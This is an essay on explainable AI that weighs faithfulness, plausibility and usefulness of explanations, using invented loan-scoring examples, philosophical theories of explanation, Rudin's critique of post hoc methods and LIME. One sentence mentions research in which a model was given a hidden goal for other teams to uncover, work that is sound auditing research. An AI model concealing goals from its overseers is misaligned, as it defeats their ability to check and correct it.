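# What counts as an explanation of an AI model: faithfulness, usefulness and the choice between readable models and added explanations

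## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or interpretability, is the study of how people can understand what an AI model does and why. Some of its methods describe a model's inner workings, some explain a single output, and some keep a model simple enough for people to read. Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good. One standard is that it matches what the model computes, and another is that it helps somebody, for instance to contest a decision or find a fault. The choice of standard affects whether to build models that people can read or to build opaque ones and explain them afterwards.

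### One refusal, three explanations

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant with a formula, counting money in thousands:

score = 2 × income − debt − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant who earns 32,000, owes 10,000 and has missed one payment scores 64 − 10 − 10 = 44, and the lender turns her down. When she asks why, the lender could show her the formula, tell her that income counted most, or tell her that she would have got the loan with 3,000 more in income, which adds the missing 6 points.

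All three answers are true, but "income counted most" is meaningful only in comparison with another applicant. Suppose the typical applicant earns 40,000, owes 8,000 and has missed no payments, and so scores 72. Compared with that applicant, the refused applicant loses 16 points for her income, 10 for the missed payment and 2 for the debt.

The best answer depends on who wants it. The applicant wants a loan, and she can learn how to get one only from the sentence about the 3,000. That sentence is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such statements for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using a refused loan as an example. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next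 time, and they argued that none of this requires an account of the model's internal logic. They add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report. Here, paying off 6,000 of debt would also have worked, and so would a clean payment record, which the applicant can no longer have. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that all such advice assumes the lender will still use the same model when she applies again.

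An engineer checking whether the refusal was a mistake would do better to start from "income counted most", because it points to the income field, where a typing error does the most damage. A scientist who wants to know how the lender's model works needs the formula. The counterfactual is not enough, because it is equally true of a different lender that ignores debt and missed payments and approves everyone who earns 35,000. This is a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether the evidence singles out one explanation or leaves several equally good ones.

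*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies the list of roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) to a loan-risk system. A bank teller must know what format to use when entering a date of birth. A back-office employee must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk, and an examiner must find out whether the system links a foreign birthplace with risk. Zednik concludes that, for several of these people, transparency means understanding what the model's variables represent in the world rather than how the model works inside. Explanations were used more narrowly in practice, at least in 2019. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that organisations mostly gave explanations of single outputs to their own engineers, for audits before release, and seldom to the people affected.

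### Why a model can be open to inspection and still opaque

The lender's formula is easy to read because it has three numbers. A trained model is a mathematical function whose numbers are learned from examples. Developers choose the function's general form and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit past cases, such as earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. In a neural network, these numbers are the weights on connections between many simple units in successive layers, and a large network has billions of them.

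The developers can print out every weight, but Zednik gives two reasons why this does not amount to understanding. The weights interact non-linearly, so the effect of one depends on the values of others, and what the network has learned often sits in patterns that do not map neatly onto single weights. Looking at units instead of weights does not solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. It also mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as people would. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

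Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik treats a system as opaque to a particular person when that person does not know the elements that matter for explaining it. A "black box" in this sense may be fully open to inspection but contain too much detail of the wrong kind.

Explanations also differ in how much of a model they cover. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt distinguishes global explanations, which concern the whole model, from local ones, which concern one output or a small group of outputs. The lender's formula is a global explanation, while the counterfactual and the remark about income are local and might both be false for another applicant.

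### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or the lender's formula, is one designed so that people can read its computation directly. A post hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces, after training, of a model that nobody can read directly. Many post hoc methods fit a second, simpler model to the original model's outputs. Mittelstadt notes that researchers often call this simpler model "the explanation", which is confusing because it is better seen as a tool for deriving statements about the original.

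A feature attribution is a post hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its share of the output. The 16, 10 and 2 points that the refused applicant lost are a feature attribution, although finding them takes no special method because the score is a sum of three terms. For a text or an image, researchers usually show the numbers as a heat map that colours the most important words or pixels.

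Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a case from the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for "Texas" that became active before it answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping the features was an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal part to see how the output changes.

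Single units respond to mixtures of things, so researchers look for better pieces to describe. One method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features and rebuild the original activity from them. A person or another model then labels each feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Šekrst and Geld stress that the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't ensure that the features mean anything to people.

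### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps a given person do something, such as predict the model's behavior, correct the model or contest its decision.

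Recent work still relies on *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. They imagine a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then comments on another model's decisions. Its comments will read well because it was trained to imitate human explanations, but nothing ties them to the other model's computation. They conclude that researchers should not ask people to rate faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

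They are just as wary of treating usefulness as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that answers questions and shows a heat map of the text with each answer. The map highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the odd-looking maps and so make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflect how the system reached its answer. The case is extreme, but even a weak correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct answers would produce some of the same effect.

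Their other main example goes the opposite way. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. If it is unfaithful, its plausibility makes matters worse. With the loan added, the examples fill all four combinations of faithfulness and usefulness:

| | Useful | Useless or worse |
|---|---|---|
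| Faithful | The refused applicant learns that 3,000 more in income would have got her the loan | The same applicant receives a print-out of every weight in a neural network |
| Unfaithful | A user spots wrong answers by the punctuation marks in a meaningless heat map | A judge relies on a convincing but false account of a prediction |

The columns, unlike the rows, depend on the person using the explanation. An engineer who wanted to copy the network would find the print-out useful, while one who tried to repair the question-answering system using its heat maps would waste a lot of time.

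Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so it must diverge from what the model does for some inputs. Every method therefore fails a strict standard, which makes the standard useless for choosing between them. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for a model that judges film reviews but not for one that answers questions, or for one group of similar inputs but not for the rest. This seems right for explanations that summarise a whole model, but a narrow claim can still be exactly true. The applicant's counterfactual is exactly true, though it leaves out nearly everything about how the lender decides.

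Suppose the lender told her only that it requires an income of 35,000. That is correct for applicants with her debt and payment record but wrong for many others. If the lender puts it this way on purpose, the statement is an idealisation, a deliberate simplification that is false in detail but makes something easier to understand. A scale of faithfulness is not enough to decide whether an idealisation should count against an explanation.

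It is also unclear how to place an explanation on the scale, because nobody can look up a model's true reasoning to compare it with. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on at least one of three assumptions: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. They describe these assumptions but do not defend them. The lender's formula satisfies the third because it is a sum, but a neural network generally does not.

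Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use almost the same definition of faithfulness and prove that three established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the disagreement partly to differences in what people take an explanation to claim. For example, "income counted most" could mean that the refusal depended on her income, which is true because she would have scored 60 with the typical income of 40,000. It could also mean that her income was enough on its own to get her refused, which is false because an applicant with her income who was typical in other respects would have scored 56 and got the loan.

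The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers readable models because their design should make their explanations more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that researchers should verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as they would any other claim. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives some words more weight than others. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others published results that cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

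### What people want from interpretability

The word "interpretability" hides some of the disagreement. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016, in print 2018) argued that it refers to several different things. People want interpretability so that they can trust a model, find clues about causes in the world, be assured that the model will hold up when conditions change, add information to their own judgement, or check that decisions are fair. These aims can conflict. For example, telling applicants how a credit score works helps them, but may also make the score a worse guide to who will repay. A borrower can improve her debt ratio, one of the score's inputs, by asking for higher credit limits while she spends as before.

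Lipton finds the same variety in the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), each input and weight might have a plain meaning (decomposability), or there might be proofs about how the training behaves (algorithmic transparency). Simple types of model do not automatically have all of these properties. A linear formula with thousands of inputs, or an unwieldy rule list, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also takes account of old age. Post hoc explanations have none of these properties but may still inform people, much as people explain their decisions without knowing how their brains reached them.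 Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, and anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to name its objective and show that the explanation meets it.

Most of these aims serve one of two goals. One is to understand how the model works for its own sake. The other is to be able to use the system, since without an explanation people cannot debug it, audit it or exercise a legal right against its owner. Mittelstadt distinguishes these as the intrinsic and instrumental value of explanations. The same distinction appears in mechanistic interpretability, which, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), has recently split into an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Pragmatic researchers often use a proxy task, a measurable task used to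 check whether their work is making progress towards a larger goal. In one example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other teams had to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the pragmatic view and treats explanations as models that are good if they enable prediction and control.

Some definitions are meant to serve both goals. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical aim with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is stricter than requiring an explanation to help users with their own tasks, and the punctuation-mark heat maps would probably fail it. But it still concerns only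 behaviour. A table listing the lender's decision for every possible applicant would behave exactly as the formula does without doing any arithmetic, so a statement that helped people predict one would help them equally with the other. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs predictions, but a scientist who mistook the table for the formula would be wrong about how the lender decides.

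## What philosophical theories of explanation say about explaining a model

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an account needs, beyond correct predictions, to count as an explanation. Some theories emphasize how the account relates to the world, and others emphasize how it relates to the person who asked.

### Four theories and their standard examples

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give the example of a steel ball that moves across a flat table. Its movement follows from the law that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close to it. The loan refusal has the same form if the scoring formula stands in for the law, because the score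 of 44 follows from the formula and the applicant's figures.

The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. When the sun stands at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines. The shadow and the angle also entail that the pole is 10 metres high, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Similarly, in the loan example, a score of 44, a debt of 10,000 and one missed payment entail an income of 32,000, but the lender's score is not the reason the applicant earns that much. A valid deduction from laws is therefore not enough for an explanation, because it can run from effect to cause.

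Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver made that direction central to their mechanist account in 2000. They held that people explain something by describing the entities and activities that regularly bring it about, from starting conditions to an end state and without gaps. In protein synthesis, for example, messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, the ribosome moves along it, and a finished protein comes off at the end. The account handles the flagpole case because sunlight passes the pole and reaches the ground, while no process runs from the shadow to the pole. It also distinguishes the lender's formula from a table of its decisions. A lender that multiplies and subtracts has a different mechanism from one that looks up an entry, so a description of one is false of the other.

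James Woodward's interventionist account of 2003 requires an explanation to answer the question "what if things had been different?" by citing causes. Something is a cause if intervening on it would change the effect or the effect's probability. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one, so the reading does not explain the storm. Likewise, a pole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, while shortening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged. Woodward prefers causal relationships that hold under a wide range of background conditions, as Yao (2021) points out in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. By that standard the refused applicant's counterfactual is a limited explanation, because the figure of 3,000 depends on her particular income, debt and payment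 record, whereas the formula answers the same kind of question for everybody. The formula and the table also respond differently to interventions inside the lender's system. Doubling the weight on income changes the score of everyone who has an income, while changing one entry in the table affects one kind of applicant.

In Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account of 1980, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the question contains a contrast that is often unstated. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve, why the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. The asker's context determines which contrast is meant and what kind of factor is relevant. Van Fraassen reversed the flagpole example with a story about a man who built a tower so that its shadow would fall on a particular terrace. Someone who asks why the tower is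 so high may correctly be told that its shadow had to reach the terrace. Critics reply that the height is due to the builder's wish, not to the shadow.

### Whether a list of weights explains an output

Erasmus and colleagues tested several theories of explanation on a medical system that judges the density of breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. The system is a neural network with 18 layers, and it sorts mammograms into four categories from fatty to dense. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. Suppose that it labels one image "dense". The four theories would accept different things as an explanation:

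| Theory | What would explain the label |
|---|---|
| Deduction from laws | Every weight, the layout of the network, the value of every pixel, and the rule that the most probable category wins |
| Mechanism | The layers and what each one does, in an unbroken chain from pixels to label |
| Intervention | The changes to the image, or to the network's internal activity, that would have changed the label |
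| Answer to a why-question | Whatever made the label "dense" rather than the alternative the questioner has in mind |

Few radiologists who received the list of weights would say it had explained the label to them, because a person cannot take the list in. Yet together with the image, the list entails the label exactly, which is more than most scientific explanations achieve. The flagpole objection does not account for the radiologists' reaction, because the network calculates in the same direction as the deduction, from pixels to label. Nor does a lack of answers to what-if questions, since anyone with a computer could change a pixel and run the calculation again.

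Erasmus and colleagues conclude that the list is still an explanation. They argue that complexity never makes a thing less explainable. If someone replaces one law in a deduction with twenty laws that together entail it, the result is harder to follow but is still a deduction, and a mechanism with a million more parts is still a mechanism. They accept that such an explanation may be bad, but maintain that it is still an explanation. They therefore reject the common belief that developers must trade a model's accuracy against its explainability, and hold that any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding.

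Their reason for separating the two is that understanding depends partly on the person. Most philosophers who write about it agree that someone who understands a thing must have an explanation of it and must also grasp that explanation, and what an engineer grasps may defeat a radiologist. It follows that people can have explanations which they do not understand, but cannot understand what they cannot explain. Erasmus and colleagues then define interpretation as the step from one explanation to another that is easier to understand. It can take several forms:

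- Someone can replace an obscure term throughout. If the original explanation mentions a variable *v*, and *v* turns out to stand for tissue that looks white on the scan, the new explanation says so.
- Someone can narrow the range of cases. A network that has learned the absolute value function computes *h(x)* = |*x*|, but for positive inputs the simpler *f(x)* = *x* is exactly right.
- Someone can approximate, by finding a simpler function *g* whose outputs stay close to those of the network's function *f*, for instance by making the total of (*f(x)* − *g(x)*)² over the inputs small.

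The replacement and the narrowing can leave every statement true, but the approximation usually introduces some falsehood, which raises the problem of idealisation.

### Páez's reply

In his chapter *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Páez answers that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes of an output, known or unknown, since every output has causes. It is false, he argues, if it means that people can always write down a true account of how the output came about.

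Páez's strongest argument against the deductive version is about laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and excluded statements that only sum up a finite number of particular facts. Páez regards a list of weights as such a summary, because it describes one artefact trained on one set of data for one purpose. Earlier in the chapter, however, he writes that a model covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs and is therefore more like a law than a single event. He needs that claim for his separate objection that theories built to explain single events cannot explain whole models, but it weakens his claim that a model has nothing general about it. It seems fairer to say that the weights define a rule that is general across inputs but holds for only one object. Such a rule is more than a list of facts, but it falls short of what Hempel wanted from a law.

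Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well. This seems mistaken, because training ends with one particular setting, which the developers can read off even though the training data may not single it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead regard exact knowledge of the weights as the special advantage of studying networks, where researchers can measure everything, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. Páez's argument does hold for outsiders, such as an applicant or a regulator, who cannot check a claim about the weights if the lender refuses to show them the model.

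His other objections have mixed success. Erasmus and colleagues had used Hempel's statistical theory, on which an explanation makes an event probable, to explain why the mammogram system is usually accurate. Páez replies that this explains the system's record rather than a single output. Saying that a reliable cat detector will probably recognise a cat only repeats that it is reliable. That seems right. He also denies that networks have mechanisms at all, because nodes pass each other numbers rather than anything physical, and he thinks talk of causes inside them is only an analogy. This counts against theories that define causes as physical processes, but it is a much weaker objection to Woodward's interventionist theory. Swapping the Texas feature for the California one changed the language model's answer, which is enough to make the feature a cause on that theory. Páez thinks a counterfactual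 theory such as Woodward's would have been the more natural choice. Erasmus and colleagues had set it aside because Woodward expects explanations to be deep or satisfying, which they regard as a matter of quality.

Páez wants the field to aim at understanding rather than explanation, and he treats understanding as a skill. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but she does not understand the warming until she can connect the two through something like the greenhouse effect. People show that they understand a system by saying what would happen if parts of it changed, or by repairing it, improving it or even gaming it. The standard for understanding depends on the context, and an account can help people meet it without being strictly true.

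Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Both sides agree that a list of weights doesn't help most people understand a model, and that understanding depends on the person. Their substantive disagreement is about truth. Erasmus and colleagues say that mapping accurately onto the world is what makes something an explanation, whereas Páez is willing to drop that requirement for the sake of understanding.

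### The case for faithfulness: explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the most developed argument that an explanation of a network should match the network. They start from the fact that many networks generalise, meaning they do well on cases outside their training data. A network can do this only if its training data contain regularities and it has learned some of them. Regularities allow shorter descriptions, just as one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. So a network that generalises must contain something like a compact account of its subject, in the form of computations over internal representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "ur-explanation" and think researchers can extract it. On their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

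Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the step from success to inner structure with a familiar argument from the philosophy of science. If scientific theories were not at least roughly true, their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle. They apply this argument first to networks and then to researchers' explanations of them. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activity in every layer, and the activity responds to interventions as the explanation implies, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong.

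Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument makes it plausible that networks contain structure worth finding, but it does not establish everything they conclude. Past theories, such as the one that treated heat as a fluid, also made successful predictions and were false. They concede that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, in which case its internal structure may not be very illuminating. Their reasoning is weakest when they conclude that a network has only one ur-explanation. Success may show that some explanation is roughly right without showing that no other is equally right.

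Their definition of mechanistic interpretability states what kind of explanation researchers should look for. It has four terms.

A **model-level** explanation concerns the network, not the product built around it. A language model gives probabilities for the next piece of text. A chatbot adds a way of choosing among them, and perhaps a search tool, stored instructions or other models. An explanation of the network may therefore explain little of why a chatbot with many such additions behaved badly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit this limit and attribute the restriction to networks to how the field happened to develop.

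An **ontic** explanation refers to things that exist. An account in which the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off a desk goes step by step, but it fails this requirement because there is no aether. In a network, these things are usually representations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for them from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity must carry information about the property it represents, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activity misrepresent the property. The Texas feature passes all three tests, since it was active when Texas was relevant, suppressing it affected the answer, and replacing it with the California feature made the model respond as if Dallas were in California.

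A **causal-mechanistic** explanation follows the process from beginning to end without gaps. For example, heat makes a metal rod's atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" does not count, because it appeals to a law, much as Hempel and Oppenheim wanted. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" also does not count, because it refers to something real but gives no steps. The term also excludes correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales, and statements of purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood.

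The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a **falsifiable** explanation as one that yields predictions a test could contradict. The claim about the Texas feature was falsifiable because the answer might have stayed "Austin" after the swap.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these terms to define one field of research, without criticising work outside it. The definition alone is not enough to judge how good an explanation is, so they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps also match. For each layer *i*, the explanation predicts an internal activity *sᵢ*, and it is explanatorily faithful over a given set of inputs to the extent that *sᵢ* is close to the model's real activity *xᵢ*.

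In the loan example, two programs could reach the same result for every possible applicant by different steps. The first might start with 2 × 32 = 64, subtract the debt to get 54, and then subtract the penalty for the missed payment to get 44. The second might add the debt and the penalty to get 20, and then compute 64 − 20 = 44. A description of the first program is therefore behaviourally faithful to the second, but it gets the middle step wrong, because it predicts 54 where the second program holds 20. This makes no difference to an applicant, but it matters to an engineer who wants to cap the total deductions, because only the second program stores that total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the Fourier method for modular addition as an explanation of a real network that passes the stricter test. They say that some other published explanations match less well layer by layer and change the model's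 performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

If this view is correct, people could explain an opaque model by uncovering structure that is already in it, instead of only telling a plausible story about it or building a readable model in its place. To find out how often this succeeds, researchers have to test explanations against the model's own computation.

On this view, an explanation must still suit its audience. A complete record of a network's calculation on one input matches every intermediate step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but they add that it is typically not a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. Being short is not enough either, since compressing a file rarely makes it easier to understand. They conclude that the best explanation depends on which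 concepts people already have and what they want to do, so someone who must guarantee a system's safety needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it. The whole programme also depends on the assumption that people can understand the concepts that matter to a network's behaviour, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "explanatory optimism" but do not argue for.

### The case for the audience: different questions need different answers

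Yao distinguishes four types of explanation and argues that people should judge them by different standards. A *diagnostic* explanation identifies what inside the model led to a particular output, such as the 10 points for a missed payment in the loan example. An *expectation* explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that more debt never raises a score. An *explication* makes an output understandable to a particular person. A *role* explanation sets out whether and how people should use the model in its setting, including who reviews a refusal and under what rules.

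He bases this on Woodward's and Craver's work, not on differences in people's tastes. Each type identifies a different place where someone could intervene. A person who asks why a network classified an image as it did may want to know which features of the image mattered, and could then change similar images. Or they may want to know how common each label was in the training data, and could then change the data. Both answers cite real causes, but one doesn't satisfy someone who wanted the other. Yao makes the same point with the example of a wrong medical prescription. Showing that a qualified doctor wrote it establishes that she was entitled to prescribe, but leaves open whether she misread a test.

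This is a strong argument against any single ranking of explanations. It is also an argument against always preferring the most detailed explanation, because a higher-level description can capture patterns that disappear in the details. People explain a computer program without tracking electrons through the processor, even though the electrons physically carry out the computation. But Yao does not treat truth as a matter of preference. He says that people can judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it is understandable. He also requires an explication to match the mechanism that produced the output, so an account that comforts the applicant but misdescribes the refusal fails by his standards too.

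*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts with a developer and a regulator who read the same feature attribution with equal care but disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge such attributions by whether they are faithful, sparse and stable. These properties concern how the attribution relates to the model and reveal little about how it relates to the question someone asked. The paper finds the same gap in Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation, because how well an answer explains depends on the why-question as well as on the answer's own merits.

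As a remedy, the paper proposes a property it calls hospitality. A hospitable record of a decision gives a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions, draws all the answers from the same decision, and shows where they diverge. Writing a separate explanation for each audience would instead let the lender tell the applicant one thing and the regulator another without anyone noticing. For the loan, the record might state that 3,000 more in income would have changed the outcome, that one missed payment counts against the applicant as much as 10,000 of debt, and that income accounts for most of the gap between this applicant and a typical one.

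### Whether a question can make truth optional

Which explanation is good depends on the question, but an explanation can satisfy the person who asked and still be wrong. In the loan example, the refused applicant lost more points for income than for anything else when compared with the typical applicant, so "mainly your income" is correct. That answer is wrong if she is instead compared with an approved applicant who has the same income and debt but has never missed a payment, and who therefore scores 54. The missed payment explains the whole difference between their scores, since their incomes are the same. The right answer changed with the comparison, but in each case the formula determined it, regardless of which answer the applicant would have found satisfying.

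On van Fraassen's account, the context settles what is relevant as well as what the contrast is. In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that without some limit on relevance almost any true fact could explain anything, so that the positions of the stars could explain why somebody died on a particular day. This is a good objection to his treatment of relevance, but he did require the facts in an answer to be true. For AI models, Woodward's test can supply the missing limit. The questioner still chooses the contrast, but interventions on the model show which factors made the difference. Changing the applicant's surname, for example, would leave her score at 44, so the fact that it begins with M is no part of any answer to why she was refused.

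The meaningless heat maps that helped users spot wrong answers are a harder case, because they were useful even though they were false as explanations of why the system answered as it did. Users relied on them to judge whether an answer was correct, and the maps indicated that accurately. Their usefulness for that purpose therefore gives no reason to accept false explanations of why a system gave its answer.

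A correct explanation can mislead because of the question it answers. A lender that compares every refused applicant with a typical applicant can truthfully mention income each time without ever drawing attention to its heavy penalty for missed payments. An applicant who has the formula can make any comparison she likes, but one who receives a single post hoc explanation gets only the comparison that the lender or the method's designer chose.

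## Whether a good explanation may simplify the model

A post hoc explanation has to be simpler than the network it explains, or people could not take it in. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that it must therefore be wrong. She is concerned with models that help to decide on matters such as bail, parole and medical treatment. By an "explanation" she means a second model that reproduces most of the first model's outputs. Her argument has four steps:

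1. The explanation either gives the same output as the original model for every input or differs from it somewhere.
2. If it gives the same output everywhere, people can use the explanation and no longer need the original.
3. If it differs somewhere, it is wrong there.
4. People cannot trust an explanation that is wrong somewhere, so they cannot trust the model behind it either.

An explanation is therefore either unnecessary or untrustworthy. The first and third steps are hard to deny. The second is right for anyone who only wants decisions, but a model that reproduces every output may still misdescribe how the original reaches them. Rudin makes this point with COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's results, found that the linear model gave weight to race,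 and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that most such systems use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Telling a defendant that he was rated a risk because he is black could then be false, even if the linear model predicts his rating correctly. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

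The fourth step is the disputed one. Rudin defends it with the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. One in ten of its accounts is wrong, and a person who receives only one cannot tell whether it is correct. This is a serious problem if the errors are scattered unpredictably. But if the developers can show that all the disagreements concern, say, self-employed applicants, everyone else can rely on the explanation. Whether to trust it therefore depends not only on the percentage but also on where the errors are and whether the user knows.

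The argument also applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. The refused applicant's counterfactual, that she would have got the loan with 3,000 more in income, is exactly true, but a lender could not use it in place of the model.

### Falsehoods that help

Scientists rely on models they know are wrong. The ideal gas law is *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its absolute temperature and *R* a constant. The usual derivation assumes that the molecules take up no space and do not attract each other, but no real molecules are like this. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions but requires two more constants for each gas.

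For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. For the same gas at the same temperature in a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 40. The ideal gas law, which is simpler, works in the large container because the molecules are so far apart that their size and attraction hardly matter, and physicists know roughly when this stops being true.

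Some philosophers defend post hoc explanations on the same grounds. They call a model explainable to a person if it comes with an explanation that enables her to understand why it decided as it did. An explanation can do this without copying the model. They regard it as an idealised model of the neural network, just as the gas law is an idealised model of a gas. It leaves out detail that nobody could follow, and gives some inputs a weight of zero to show that they hardly matter in this case.

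A good explanation may even leave out things that matter. Vampire bats that have fed sometimes share blood with bats that have not, and biologists have used a model in which bats repay favours to explain how this habit could spread. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Chance and sexual reproduction affect which traits spread in real bats, but including them would hide the effect of repayment, which the model is meant to show.

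A simplification is a permissible idealisation, rather than just an error, only if what it leaves out or distorts makes no difference to the answer to the question asked. One can test this by putting the missing detail back. Adding the attraction between molecules to the calculation for the 25-litre container barely changes the pressure, so it can be left out. A claim that race determined the defendant's rating may fail the test, because the role of race may disappear once his age and criminal history are added.

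Whether an explanation leaves out too much depends on the question it is meant to answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Such a map may be enough to show which parts of the picture the network ignores, but it doesn't explain why the network chose "husky" rather than "flute", because it leaves out what the network did with the highlighted parts.

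### An approximation that holds only nearby

Many post hoc explanations are meant to be accurate only near one input. One of the best-known methods is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

Take a second invented lender, whose score is not a simple sum. Again in thousands:

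score = 2 × income − debt² ÷ 10

It also approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000 scores 80 − 40 = 40, so the lender refuses him. Near his figures, each extra thousand of debt costs about 4 points, and a method like LIME would find something close to this:

score ≈ 40 + 2 × (income − 40) − 4 × (debt − 20)

Suppose he asks whether paying off 3,000 would be enough. The approximation gives 52 and the lender's own formula gives 51.1, so the answer is yes either way, even though the approximation is wrong about how the lender calculates, since the lender squares the debt.

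The same approximation could mislead a journalist who used it to describe the lender's policy. For a person who earns 20,000 and has no debt, it gives a score of 80 and predicts approval, but the lender's formula gives 40 and the lender refuses the person. The error arises because the journalist's description has to cover people for whom the curve in the formula matters. The first applicant could make the same mistake if he used the approximation to plan several years ahead.

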